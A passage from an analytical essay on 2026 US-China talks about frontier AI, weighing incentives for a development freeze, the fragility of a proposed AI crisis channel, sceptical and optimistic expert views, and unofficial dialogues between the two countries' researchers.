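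A government that cares about rank would accept a freeze only if it expected to lose ground without one. If China thought it would drop to 25, it would prefer to stay at 40. But the two sides can't both lose ground to each other, so both could want a freeze for this reason only if at least one had misjudged the race. In 2026 neither side seems to have expected to lose ground. Bessent thinks China came to the table because it is behind, and Chinese commentators think Washington did because it is losing its lead.

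Leaders who feared an accident enough might still accept a limit, as the earlier payoffs for a mutual disaster suggest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the New York talks, urged the two governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would slow down on its own as a precaution, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

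The Geneva talks are an exception to this inference. They didn't require either side to give up any power, yet they lapsed. Agreement is possible when neither side has to give up much, but officials also need a reason to keep meeting.

### Sceptics, optimists and unofficial talks

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also praised AI as a means of global competition. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the first meeting to settle at most basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The New York meeting did not publicly settle those terms.

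The most specific doubt is about institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can endorse talks, but the result is "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize follow-up. The published record since September fits that description well.

Sceptics can also point to Beijing's treatment of earlier channels. China cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan before mentioning AI. Beijing might therefore stop answering an AI line in a crisis, when a warning would matter most.

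Optimists see value in routine contact. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". The old hotline, an encrypted telegraph link, worked that way. Its operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew that the line worked and that somebody was there. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that picking something relatively easy first could build trust, but he meant farm trade, which he contrasted with AI. His advice therefore supports starting small more than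 it supports hopes for the AI talks.

Chinese academics disagree mainly over how much to attempt. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the May summit. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants narrow projects, including exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and agreed terminology. She also warns that either side could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

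Experts have discussed these projects unofficially for years. In 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre began a dialogue on AI and national security that included former officials and retired officers. In 2023 researchers from American AI companies met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. Yuyuan Tantian consulted some people who had taken part in such talks, and its proposal for common definitions resembles what Tsinghua scholars had asked for. The experts may not have persuaded anyone, though, since negotiators designing an alert system would soon ask the same questions themselves.

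Unofficial talks can also continue when governments stop speaking. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move ahead of Washington in building trust with China. Companies in California train many of the models that a warning would concern, although a state government cannot speak for the American military or relax federal chip controls.

I would trust the optimists more if the two governments took a routine step with the line, such as publishing the names of the offices that answer it or reporting a drill. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could do either there without giving up any power.
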